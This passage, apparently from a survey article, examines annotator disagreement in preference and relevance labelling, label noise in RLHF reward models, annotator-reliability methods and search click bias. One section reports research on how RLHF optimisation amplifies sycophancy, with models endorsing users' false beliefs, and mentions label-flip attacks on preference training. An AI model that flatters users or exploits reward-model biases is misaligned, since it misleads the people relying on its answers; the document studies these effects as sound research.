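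The researchers sorted 44 such cases, in each of which one person had rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement errors and 1 as a real but unstable preference. These shares don't show how common each type is among all ratings, because the sample contains only contradictions. The sorting also depends on the researchers' own view of what people can have opinions about. They classed every contradiction about a greeting or a thank-you as a non-attitude, although a bored annotator who moves a slider carelessly would produce the same contradictory ratings.

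### How much annotators of preference data agree

HelpSteer2-Preference stores each annotator's choice as a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a −3 against a 3 counts 36 times as much as a 1 against a 2. The raw labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489. This isn't directly comparable with the Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 for CH-Wang and colleagues' long responses, because only the weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

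Wang and colleagues then applied the filter used in HelpSteer3, which keeps the closest three labels for each pair and drops the pair if those labels span more than two steps. A pair labelled −3, −1, 2 and 3, for instance, is dropped because its closest three labels, −1, 2 and 3, span four steps. This filter removed 10% of the pairs and raised weighted kappa to 0.843. They also removed the 22% of pairs whose average label rounded to zero, such as one labelled −1, −1 and 1, and kappa rose to 0.878.

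Part of this rise would occur even if annotators chose at random, because the filter selects labels that agree. If five annotators each tossed a coin to choose between two responses, any two would agree half the time, and kappa would be zero. At least three of the five tosses would always match, so keeping only the three most similar labels for each pair of responses would raise kappa to 1. The filter also raises kappa in HelpSteer2-Preference, but by less, because the scale has more than two options and some pairs had only three annotators, so none of their labels could be dropped.

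A kappa of 0.878 therefore describes only the labels kept after filtering, and does not predict how often a new annotator would agree with them. To estimate that, a developer could set aside one randomly chosen label per pair before any filtering and compare it with the labels that are kept.

Filtering may still produce better training data. Wang and colleagues note that reward models trained on the earlier HelpSteer2 ratings scored above 80% on the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, while models trained on three other public datasets scored 60% or lower. They blame noisy labels for such poor results. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. Filtering can also do harm, depending on why people disagreed. Removing a pair makes sense if someone misclicked, but if the annotators split because some valued kindness and others completeness,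 removing it hides the disagreement, and the developer then chooses between those values without noticing.

### Filtering people instead of labels

A developer can also discard every label from annotators who seem inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so in the PluriHarms data reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13 points.

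The verdicts come from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. They compared draws from all annotators with draws from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half. Keeping only the more consistent half reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and keeping only the less consistent half reversed 11 (7%). The headline figure of 18.6% matches the sum of the two, so the effect of removing the less consistent annotators is closer to 11%.

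Some of those reversals would happen by chance. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, whose average ratings are more likely to lie near the cut-off, so changing the annotators can easily move those averages across it. Dropping a random half of the annotators would show how many reversals to expect by chance, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report this comparison.

On average, the consistent half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful than the other half did. If the halves are equal in size, discarding either one moves the overall average by about 6.5 points.

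PluriHarms could only measure inconsistency indirectly, because nobody rated the same prompt twice. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by how much the same person's ratings varied across random groups of prompts.

But the prompts within a theme can range from mild to severe. Someone who rates four of them 20, 40, 60 and 80 may be telling them apart, while someone who rates all four 90 shows no variation. Dividing by each person's usual variation corrects for people who spread their ratings widely everywhere, but a person who condemns a whole theme can still score as more consistent than one who distinguishes between its prompts. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness that Ghafouri and colleagues found, and it makes the measure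 a doubtful reason to discard anyone's judgments.

Their more direct evidence comes from three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, where 17% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. But the prompts may not have been equivalent, since a single researcher decided that they were, and participants as a group rated one version of the reactor request 15 points lower than the other. The researchers also initially found 136 conflicting pairs of ratings in PRISM, but only 65 of these concerned identical responses. For the rest, people may have had good reason to change their score.

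### What each correction can fix

TREC has long supplied written narratives to address differences in how assessors read a topic, but there is little evidence that they raise agreement. Scholer and colleagues found that assessors contradicted themselves on 13% of duplicates for unusually long topics, compared with 15 to 19% for other topics, and judged the difference too small to attribute to length. The four re-judging studies also show no clear benefit from longer requests, although their documents differed too much for a fair comparison.

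Parry and colleagues tested narratives on three queries, chosen for low, medium and high agreement. They wrote two narratives for each query and gave one to each half of the assessors. Agreement was higher on the medium-agreement query than on the low-agreement one, by 24% in one group and 46% in the other. From the medium-agreement query to the high-agreement one, it fell by 8% in one group and rose by 19% in the other. These figures compare different queries, so they do not measure the effect of adding a narrative to a given query. In several cases, assessors working from different narratives still agreed well. The researchers concluded that the ambiguity of the query itself mattered most.

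For preference labels, the nearest equivalent would be a note in which the prompt's writer explains what they wanted. In the loan example, "I need to know the worst that can happen" would settle most of the disagreement in favour of A. If both annotators knew that the borrower also wanted kindness, they could still disagree about how much it should count.

Hidden duplicates, which an annotator judges twice without being told, can expose careless mistakes and unsettled opinions. They don't catch differences in how annotators interpret the criteria, since a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass every check. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. On their example budget of $5,000 for 10,000 labels, 500 repeats would add $250.

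At the low end, those numbers allow only a rough check. If an annotator truly repeats 80% of their choices, a test with 20 repeats has a margin of error of about plus or minus 17 percentage points. That is precise enough to catch someone who answers at random, but not to rank the others. A gap of 20 items may also be too short, because nearby duplicates may test memory more than judgment. In every collection that Scholer and colleagues studied, even the duplicates that assessors judged consistently were more than 30 documents apart on average. Memory may also help explain why the rate of contradictions halved, from 16% to 8%, when assessors found documents by running their own searches, which probably placed similar documents close together.

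Using several annotators per item works well against careless mistakes. If each annotator independently picks the better response 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. When the disagreement is about taste, there is no right answer, and a small panel may not reflect the larger group. If 60% of all annotators would choose A, a majority of a five-person panel will choose B about 32% of the time.

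Keeping the full distribution of labels preserves such splits instead of reducing them to a single label. In search, Demeester and colleagues estimate how likely a random user is to find a document relevant, given the grade one assessor assigned, rather than assuming that each document has one true label. They base this estimate on a set of documents that two assessors have judged. If the second assessor judged relevant 85% of the documents that the first had called "highly relevant", a new document with that grade would count as 0.85 of a relevant document. Only part of the collection needs to be judged twice.

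A reward model can learn from shares in a similar way. Suppose three of five annotators prefer A, and let d be A's score minus B's. If the developer records a win for A, the usual loss keeps falling as the gap grows. If the developer records the split, the loss becomes

−0.6 × log sigmoid(d) − 0.4 × log sigmoid(−d),

which is lowest when sigmoid(d) is 0.6, at a gap of about 0.41. Training then stops pushing the scores apart once they reflect the split. With five annotators that split is itself a rough estimate, since a population divided 80 to 20 will produce a three-to-two panel about a quarter of the time.

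A single score describes an average person. Li and colleagues instead adapted safety models to individual raters, and the models predicted those people's harm ratings better. That approach assumes that each rater has stable views to learn. When five people compare a pair of responses and split three to two, they can have firm opinions or be choosing at random, and the split alone isn't enough to tell which. Showing them the same pair again some weeks later would help, because people with firm opinions would mostly repeat their choices.

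## Whether disagreement changes the result

Despite such disagreement, most test collections use one assessor per topic. Voorhees justifies this in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* by arguing that only the systems' relative scores matter. A strict assessor who lowers every system's score by the same amount doesn't affect the comparison.

### Mixing three assessors' judgments

Lesk and Salton, and later Burgin, found that the order of systems held on small collections. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested the argument on TREC's much larger ones. For 48 topics from TREC-4, the 1995 round, she had judgments from three assessors per topic. The primary assessor had judged the whole pool. Two secondary assessors then re-judged up to 200 documents that the primary had accepted and 200 that the primary had rejected. NIST used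 14 assessors in all. The experiment had four steps:

1. For each topic, pick one of the three assessors at random and use that person's judgments. The 48 picks make one complete judgment file, which NIST might have produced if it had assigned its assessors differently.
2. Score every TREC-4 run with this file by mean average precision, and rank the runs.
3. Repeat with new random picks. Three choices for each of 48 topics allow 3^48 files, or about 8 × 10^22, so a sample has to do.
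4. Compare the rankings by Kendall's tau, and count how often each pair of runs changes order.

The count in the last step gives each pair's swap rate, the share of files that rank the two runs in the less common order. If run A beats run B under 9,700 of 10,000 files, the pair's swap rate is 3%. The rate can't exceed 50%.

NIST gives the mean tau between rankings as 0.938, which means that two rankings disagreed about roughly 3% of the pairs of runs. The scores themselves depended much more on the assessor. Voorhees found similar stability with other measures and with pooled opinions, such as counting a document as relevant if any of the three assessors accepted it. For TREC-6, the second set of judgments came from the University of Waterloo instead of NIST, and the order of systems again held. (A summary by Parry and colleagues gives 0.890 as the tau from Voorhees's study. It doesn't name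 the collection, so the lower figure may refer to TREC-6.)

Much of this stability comes from averaging. Suppose that changing the assessor on one topic shifts the gap between two systems by a random amount, typically about 0.10. Over 50 topics the shifts partly cancel, and the average gap typically moves by only 0.014, so two systems whose average scores differ by 0.05 will rarely change places.

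The order of systems is less stable when each topic's score depends on very few documents. *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents* (Voorhees, 2001) reports that TREC assessors often disagreed about which page was best for a topic, and that scores based on the best page alone varied widely between assessors. Demeester and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Bailey and others in which the comparison of systems changed significantly when assessors had different tasks and subject knowledge. They also cite work by Carterette and Soboroff, who found effects on graded measures and described several types of error-prone assessor, including pessimistic and lazy ones.

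### A repeat with newer systems

When Parry and colleagues had eight academics re-judge the 2019 Deep Learning collection, they also repeated Voorhees's ranking test. They drew 10,000 mixed judgment files and ranked the systems by nDCG over the top ten results. The mean tau with the official ranking was 0.897, or 0.879 with only the new assessors' judgments. The rankings therefore disagreed on the order of about 5% and 6% of pairs of systems, respectively, even though the topics had no narratives and the assessors used four grades.

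Some individual systems moved much further, including several built on language models or distilled from them (trained to imitate a larger model's output). Older systems that match words hardly changed rank. Runs in which GPT-4o reordered the results of BM25, a traditional word-matching method, fell significantly, but GPT-4o was more stable when it reordered the results of a neural system. RankZephyr, a smaller model distilled from larger ones, often rose. Some pairs of a language model and another neural ranker often swapped places despite large differences in score.

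Parry and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o is sensitive to the order in which it receives passages, a weakness that RankZephyr's training was designed to reduce. That sensitivity could explain a poor ranking, though it's less clear why changing the assessor would expose it.

Tau can stay high despite such shifts because it counts every pair of systems equally. Eighty systems form 3,160 pairs. If one system falls ten places and the rest keep their order, only ten pairs change, and tau drops by 0.006. A researcher who cares about that one system therefore learns little from tau.

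Parry and colleagues also scored people as if they were search systems, by ranking the passages by the new assessors' grades and comparing that ranking with the original judgments. The average of two assessors' grades scored 0.81 ± 0.05. The best automatic systems score 0.78 to 0.80, so they are indistinguishable from the human ranking on this measure, although they still find fewer of the relevant passages. A system that scored well above 0.81 would match one assessor's opinions better than other informed people can. The researchers treat 0.81 as a practical ceiling for the collection, and they warn that years of tuning against the same labels may have fitted systems to the original assessors' preferences.

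### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

The argument for using one assessor per topic assumes that errors do not favour one system, that researchers average scores over many topics, and that they use the labels only to compare systems. All three assumptions are less secure when the labels are used to train a reward model.

Whether errors favour one side depends on their source. An undirected error has nothing to do with the responses' features, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button. A directed error favours some feature, such as length or agreement with the user. If a share ε of labels is flipped at random, a response that should win with probability p wins with probability

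p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

For p = 0.73 and ε = 0.20, this gives 0.584 + 0.054, or about 0.64. The preference is weaker, but the same response is still preferred, as it would be at any flip rate below 50%.

Now suppose that the better of two responses is also the shorter, and that careful annotators would choose it 60% of the time. If a quarter of the labels go to the longer response because of its length, the shorter one can win only among the other three quarters. Its win rate is then 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45, so the worse response comes out ahead. The order reverses once more than about 17% of labels follow length. If the true win rate is 0.73, that threshold rises to about 32%.

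Averaging also works differently in preference data. Each prompt often has only one pair, so errors have to cancel across prompts, as the reward model fits one set of parameters to all of them. Random flips tend to cancel, but a bias toward long answers recurs from prompt to prompt, so more data reinforces it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about errors caused by annotators' condition while they work. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their judgments can shift together, and the reward model will probably learn the shift as if it were a preference. The paper proposes ways to audit for the problem, but its claim that the reward model learns the shift rests on reasoning and earlier work on label noise.

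### When a model is trained on the score

RLHF breaks the third premise, because it uses the scores to change the model. In the standard mathematical description, the trained model gives each response a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(β × score),

where β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose that a model starts out equally likely to give the shorter, better response or the longer, worse one, and that the reward model learns exactly the gap that the labels imply.

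| Labels | Better response wins | Learned score gap | Better response after training, β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |
| 20% flipped at random | 56% | 0.24 | 56% | 92% |
| 25% go to the longer response | 45% | −0.20 | 45% | 12% |

When labels are flipped at random, stronger optimisation still makes the better response more common. But if errors favour the worse response enough to give it a narrow majority of labels, stronger optimisation makes it a large majority of outputs. These results come from an idealised model, but experiments on agreement with users show the same pattern.

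Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study responses that endorse a user's false belief. They show that optimisation makes agreement more common if agreeing responses are over-represented among those with high scores. For weak optimisation, the condition is that agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. If the model almost never agrees with the user before optimisation, there is little agreement to amplify.

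They trace that gap in scores back to the labels. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, the gap depends on the average log-odds with which annotators prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. Winning most comparisons isn't enough to make that average positive. For example, if the agreeing response wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of pair but only 1% of the time in the tenth, its average log-odds are −0.09, because the tenth kind lowers the average by more than the other nine raise it.

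To see how often the gap occurs, the researchers added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that accepted the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled N responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, a procedure called best-of-N. Increasing N made agreement more common on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average score, and less common on the rest.

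Averaging this result across prompts can hide failures. A reward model that prefers the correction on 60 to 70% of prompts looks sound on average, but a user who asks one of the remaining questions gets a worse answer as optimisation proceeds. The experiment tested the reward models, not the annotators whose labels trained them, so it doesn't prove that biased labels caused every failure.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the problem is worse when prompt writers label the responses, since they may share the mistaken belief. No one has tested this directly.

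### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Most experiments on label noise add errors at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which swaps the chosen and rejected responses in a fixed share of randomly selected pairs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead used random labels on the HelpSteer2 data. With 25% of labels random, a reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, close to the result without added noise. With all labels random, it scored 0.532, near chance. A random label is correct about half the time, so making 25% of labels random does roughly as much damage as flipping 12.5% of them.

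In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped the labels on up to half of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters and tested them on pairs with unaltered labels. For the smaller model, flipping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% flipped. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses fell much faster, halving at a flip rate of about 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger.

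Wu treats the steady accuracy as a failure to detect corruption. The formula for random flips also predicts steady accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. For a pair with a true score gap of 1, the formula predicts that the learned gap halves when about 23% of labels are flipped, which is between Wu's two results.

Besides shrinking the gaps, flipping labels made the reward models worse at choosing responses, an effect the formula leaves out. Wu used the damaged models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the choices with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. The gain from choosing shrank as more labels were flipped, and disappeared with 50% flipped. Each damaged model's own score kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer watching that score would have seen apparent progress. With limited data,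 undirected errors do spoil some of the ordering. The comparison somewhat favours the undamaged model, however, because the judge was trained on the same original labels.

Randomly flipping labels may also make a reward model rely more on surface features. In Wu's figures for 50% conflict, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no flips to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. Random errors can thus strengthen a model's preference for longer responses, perhaps because length remains easy to learn when the evidence about quality is weak.

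Wu then flipped 30% of the pairs, choosing them by score gap. Flipping those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. He concludes that errors on close calls, where people are most likely to make them, are especially harmful. The result is puzzling because in a simple linear reward model the clearest pairs carry the most information, so reversing them should do the most damage. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak support for spending more money on close pairs.

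The unaltered labels in these experiments weren't clean either. Wu cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the HH-RLHF annotators. If every pair had a right answer and both groups erred independently at the same rate, each would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Flipping 20% of the labels would then raise the true error rate from about 25% to 35%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives a higher estimate of the dataset's noise, 39%, and argues that it is concentrated in complex or ambiguous prompts. Both estimates count real differences in taste as mistakes, so they are probably too high.

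Experiments on directed errors, which all lean the same way, are rarer. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a true score that is a weighted sum of 20 features and a biased labeller who adds a fixed extra weighting, whose size the experimenter can increase. In the extreme case, an attacker chooses which labels to flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that methods for training on a fixed set of preferences mostly assume random noise, although an attacker can steer a model by flipping a small, well-chosen subset of labels.

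Annotators can't be relied on to notice when their choice is recorded wrongly. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared pairs of responses, and on some trials the next page showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen. They failed to object in 91% of 200 such cases, and many wrote reasons for preferring the response they had rejected. Asking annotators to explain their choices therefore won't reliably catch a software fault that reverses labels. The result doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, since people made them before the swap.

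### Repeated labels and unreliable annotators

The usual remedy for random errors is to collect more labels for each pair. For the pair that careful annotators would decide 60 to 40, if 20% of labels are flipped at random, a single label favours the better response 56% of the time, a majority of five 61%, and a majority of 101 89%. If instead a quarter of the labels go to the longer response because of its length, and that response is the worse one, the figures fall from 45% for a single label to 41% for five and 16% for 101, so adding annotators with the same bias makes the wrong result more likely.

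A majority vote also counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each person's reliability without knowing the right answers, which Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, cite as a classical approach to annotator noise. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies this type of method to preference labels. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person records each answer when the true preference is A, B or a tie. The estimation alternates between two steps:

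1. Given the current tables, calculate how likely each answer is to be the true preference for each pair.
2. Given those probabilities, recalculate each annotator's table from the labels that person gave.

The steps repeat until the estimates settle. The annotator's reliability score is the average of the table's correct entries. Training excludes pairs whose most likely answer is a tie.

Suppose that one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first chooses A and the other two choose B, so a majority vote gives B. If A and B were equally likely at the start, the odds in favour of A are 9 from the first annotator, divided by 1.5 for each of the others, which makes 4 to 1. Weighting the annotators by their accuracy therefore gives A, with 80% confidence.

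The gain depends on how much annotators differ in reliability. *Mix and Match* (2018) compared the method with majority voting on crowd workers' relevance labels, using NIST's judgments as the standard, and found that it did better on the collection where workers varied more in reliability. The method also needs more than one label per pair, because it estimates annotators' accuracy from their agreement with each other.

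*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment* argues that the scores don't unfairly penalise annotators who received many ambiguous pairs. That seems doubtful, because the basic method has no separate term for difficulty. An evenly split pair counts half for and half against each person who judged it, which pulls their scores towards chance.

Dawid-Skene estimation handles random mistakes and one person's habits. It can't correct a bias that most annotators share, because it infers the truth from their agreement. If four people choose the longer response out of habit and a fifth reads both carefully, the fifth will look unreliable and lose influence. The same can happen to someone whose tastes differ from the majority's.

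### Noise-aware losses and outside evidence

A developer can instead leave the labels alone and change the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives a version for direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods that skip the reward model. If each label has a known probability ε of being flipped, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε).

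For a pair with a score gap of 1, the ordinary loss is 0.31 with the right label and 1.31 with the wrong one. Correcting for a 20% flip rate changes these losses to −0.02 and 1.65. With four right labels for every wrong one, the corrected loss averages 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels. The correction fails at a flip rate of 50%, where it divides by zero and the labels contain no information.

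According to the textbook, real flip rates mostly lie between 5% and 20%, which is lower than the estimates for HH-RLHF. A developer who guesses the rate wrongly will shrink or stretch the score gaps. Applied at 20% to the 0.64 preference, the formula recovers the true 0.73. But it can make the estimate worse when the error is directed. Applied at the same rate to the 0.45 that came from favouring length, it gives 0.42, which is further from the true 0.60.

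*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) drops the assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong. It trains a small network to estimate the chance that a label is flipped from the content of each pair and the relation between its two responses. This suits errors that cluster in difficult prompts, and it could in principle give less weight to labels that track response length. But it is impossible to tell from preference labels alone whether people chose long answers out of habit or because those answers were better, so the method depends on its assumptions about true preferences.

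Correcting a shared bias therefore requires evidence from outside the biased labels. When the feature behind the bias is known, a developer can subtract a penalty for it from the score. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making agreement more common than in the original model. If agreeing responses all score 0.5 too high, the penalty is 0.5. Applying the penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement with false beliefs, and the model being trained may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that penalising one feature can also push optimisation towards another.

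When the feature is unknown, a smaller set of more trustworthy labels can reveal the bias. Cai and colleagues use many comparisons by language models to narrow down the plausible scores, and a few comparisons by people to choose among them. For 20 responses and 100 human comparisons, they approximate the expected error from human labels alone as 0.095. Using the models' shared ranking and fitting only its strength to the human labels reduces this to 0.005, plus any error from a real difference between the models' ranking and people's. If that difference adds more than 0.09, the total error is larger than with human labels alone. With 1,000 human comparisons, this limit falls to 0.009, because more labels reduce the error from scarce data but not the difference between models and people. Cai and colleagues therefore weight the models' judgments according to how well they predict the human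 labels.

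## Why clicks depend on rank

Click logs contain a similar shared bias, called position bias: users tend to click on results because they rank highly. A result at rank 8 may get no clicks because it is irrelevant or because nobody scrolled down to it, and the log looks the same in both cases.

### Watching students use Google

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, recorded where people looked before they clicked. They gave Cornell undergraduates ten questions to answer with Google. For five, the students had to find a particular page, such as the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan, and for the other five a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain. The students chose their own queries. An eye tracker recorded their fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one spot for roughly a quarter of a second.

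In the first phase, 34 students saw Google's results in the normal order, and 29 recordings were usable. The second phase had 22 students and 16 usable recordings. Of those 16 students, six saw the normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page, usually ten results, in reverse. Software between the students and Google reordered the results and removed the advertisements. None of the students suspected that the results had been changed.

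In the first phase, students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. They looked at lower results less often, and attention was low but fairly even from about the seventh result down, where they had to scroll. They mostly read from top to bottom. Before clicking on the third result, they had looked at the second in 83% of cases and the first in 74%.

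Reversing the results moved the average rank of a clicked result from 2.66 to 4.03. The average would have stayed at 2.66 if students had clicked purely by rank, and would have risen to about 8.3 on a page of ten if they had clicked the same results wherever they appeared. The actual increase was about a quarter of that increase, which is a rough measure of how much students followed the content. They also clicked less when the results were reversed, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80.

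### Swapping the top two results

The swapped pages allow a closer test. Separate judges compared the results by how promising their titles and text extracts looked, and the researchers counted clicks on the top two:

| Order shown | Judged more relevant | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
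| Normal | Equal | 9 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| Swapped | Equal | 11 | 3 | 0 | 36 |

Students clicked the more relevant result more often when it came first. On swapped pages where they clicked only one of the two results, they chose the more relevant one 15 times out of 16 when it came first and 7 out of 17 when it came second. On normal pages, the figures were 19 out of 20 and 2 out of 7. Where the judges rated the two results equally, the first got 20 of the 24 single clicks across both conditions.

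The normal pages alone could not rule out another explanation for the first result's advantage. Google's first result may be much better than the second when it is better, and only slightly worse when it is worse. After the two were swapped, any such large differences in quality favored the result shown second, but the result shown first still had an advantage.

*Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), a longer account of the same study, reports p = 0.003 for both comparisons. But the swapped figures come from only five students, and the test treats each student's many results pages as independent. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is uncertain.

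The pages were also simpler than many that people see today. Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva (2025), in *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements*, recorded 47 people on 2,776 Google results pages for shopping queries, and all but 26 of those pages had advertisements.

### Looking, trusting and comparing

Higher-ranked results get more clicks partly because users are more likely to examine them, that is, to look at them. Users can't click on a result they never look at, however relevant it is. This explains why results far down the page get few clicks, but not why the first result gets more clicks than the second, since students looked at both about equally often.

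Joachims and colleagues attributed that gap to trust bias, meaning that people click on a high-ranked result partly because they trust the search engine's ordering. But in 2007 they concluded only that position influences clicks, and offered trust as a conjecture.

Their own data support that caution. Students viewed the top two results about equally often overall, but when they clicked on the first, they had already looked at the second only 57% of the time. The true figure is probably somewhat higher because the tracker missed some glances, but students still often clicked on the first result without comparing it with the second. Taking the first acceptable result produces the same clicks as trusting Google.

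An annotator giving a preference label can't overlook either response if they read both in full, but they could still favour the one that came first.

The 2005 paper also describes a "quality bias", in which a click depends on how good the surrounding results are. Students clicked less relevant results when the top of the page was worse. The researchers numbered the results on each page from most to least relevant, according to the judges. Clicked results in the top five positions averaged 2.67 on normal and swapped pages and 3.27 on reversed ones. The 2007 analysis, which compares only normal and reversed pages, gives 2.10 and 2.45.

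This shows that a click doesn't indicate a fixed level of relevance. It's weaker evidence that neighbouring results change how people judge a given result. The best results on reversed pages were at the bottom, where many students never looked, so they may have chosen the best of what they saw. Some later click models do include comparison between neighbours. *Investigating the Robustness of Counterfactual Learning to Rank Models* (2024) simulates users with one such model, in which people compare adjacent results before deciding whether to click.

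### What a skipped result reveals

To avoid these biases, Joachims and colleagues treat a click as a preference for the clicked result over any skipped results ranked above it. For example, a user who clicks on results 1, 3 and 5 is taken to prefer result 3 to result 2, and result 5 to results 2 and 4. The click on result 1 produces no preference because no result ranks above it. The rule avoids trust bias by counting only clicks that go against the engine's order, and it mostly compares results that the user has seen.

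The researchers checked this rule and several others against the judges' preferences, leaving out ties:

| Rule | Normal order, phase one | Swapped | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked result beats those skipped above it | 81% | 80% | 83% |
| Last clicked result beats those skipped above it | 83% | 78% | 85% |
| Later click beats earlier click | 67% | 37% | 29% |
| Clicked result beats the next one down, if unclicked | 84% | 67% | 70% |

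The skip-above rule's accuracy did not drop significantly when the order of the results changed. Two judges agreed 89.5% of the time in phase one, so the preferences inferred from clicks came fairly close to those people give when asked directly. When judges in phase two assessed the full web pages instead of the extracts, the rule's accuracy was 78%, compared with 86% agreement between judges. Users choose what to click before they have read the page, so some of their choices are wrong.

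The last rule in the table looks better than it is because it always agrees with the engine's order. A user who blindly clicked the first result every time would therefore score 62% on normal pages.

About 40% of the queries in phase two received no clicks. The 2007 analysis also uses these. If a student clicked on nothing, typed a new query and then clicked on a result, the researchers assumed that this result was more relevant than the top two from the failed query. The judges agreed 84% of the time.

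The skip-above rule has a serious weakness as a source of training data, because every preference it produces favours a lower-ranked result over a higher-ranked one. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, warn that a system trained on such pairs tends to learn the reverse of the current ranking. Suppose nine users in ten click on the first result and leave satisfied, while the tenth skips it and clicks on the second. The nine produce no pairs, and the tenth produces one, which favours the second result. That pair may be right for the tenth user, but a system trained on this log would put the wrong result first for most people.

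*To Model or to Intervene* (Jagerman, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2019) describes a later method that also compares clicked results with the first unclicked one, but weights the pairs to offset the effect of rank.

### Two models of how people click

Researchers can also model how clicks arise and work back to relevance. The position-based model treats a click as the product of two probabilities:

P(click) = P(examined at rank k) × P(relevant)

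The first factor, whether users examine a result, depends only on its rank, and the second, whether they would find it relevant, depends only on the result and the query. If users always examine the result at rank 1 and examine the one at rank 4 half the time, a result that 60% of them would find relevant gets clicks from 60% of users at rank 1 and 30% at rank 4.

To separate the effect of examination from that of relevance, researchers need to see the same result at different ranks. The average click rate at each rank doesn't measure examination alone, because search engines put better results higher up. Propensity weighting uses estimates of examination to count clicks at rarely examined ranks more heavily. According to *Generalized Position-Based Model*, the position-based model used for this weighting is still one of the two most widely adopted click models for estimating a ranking's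 quality from logs, but it can introduce significant bias when its assumptions are wrong.

The basic model has no place for trust, since it assumes that everyone who examines a relevant result clicks on it and that nobody clicks on an irrelevant one. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, relax both assumptions. Let θ be the probability that a user examines rank k and γ the probability that the result is relevant. Let a be the chance that a user who examines a relevant result at that rank clicks on it, and b the chance of a click on an irrelevant one. Then

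P(click) = θ × [a × γ + b × (1 − γ)].

They fitted this model to millions of searches in Gmail and Google Drive. They found that a barely changed with rank, while b was much higher at the top. Users rarely passed over a relevant result they had examined, but they were more willing to click on an irrelevant one if it ranked highly. These values are estimates, since nobody judged the emails and files and the model had to infer relevance from the logs. The model also can't show whether trust or something else makes b higher at the top.

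In the cascade model, a user reads down the list, clicks on the first result that seems relevant, and stops. If rᵢ is the probability that a user finds result i relevant, then

P(click on result i) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rᵢ₋₁) × rᵢ.

Three results with r = 0.5 would get clicks from 50%, 25% and 12.5% of users. If r₁ were 0.9 instead, the second result would get clicks from only 5% of users, even though r₂ is still 0.5. The chance that a user examines a result therefore depends on the results above it as well as on its rank.

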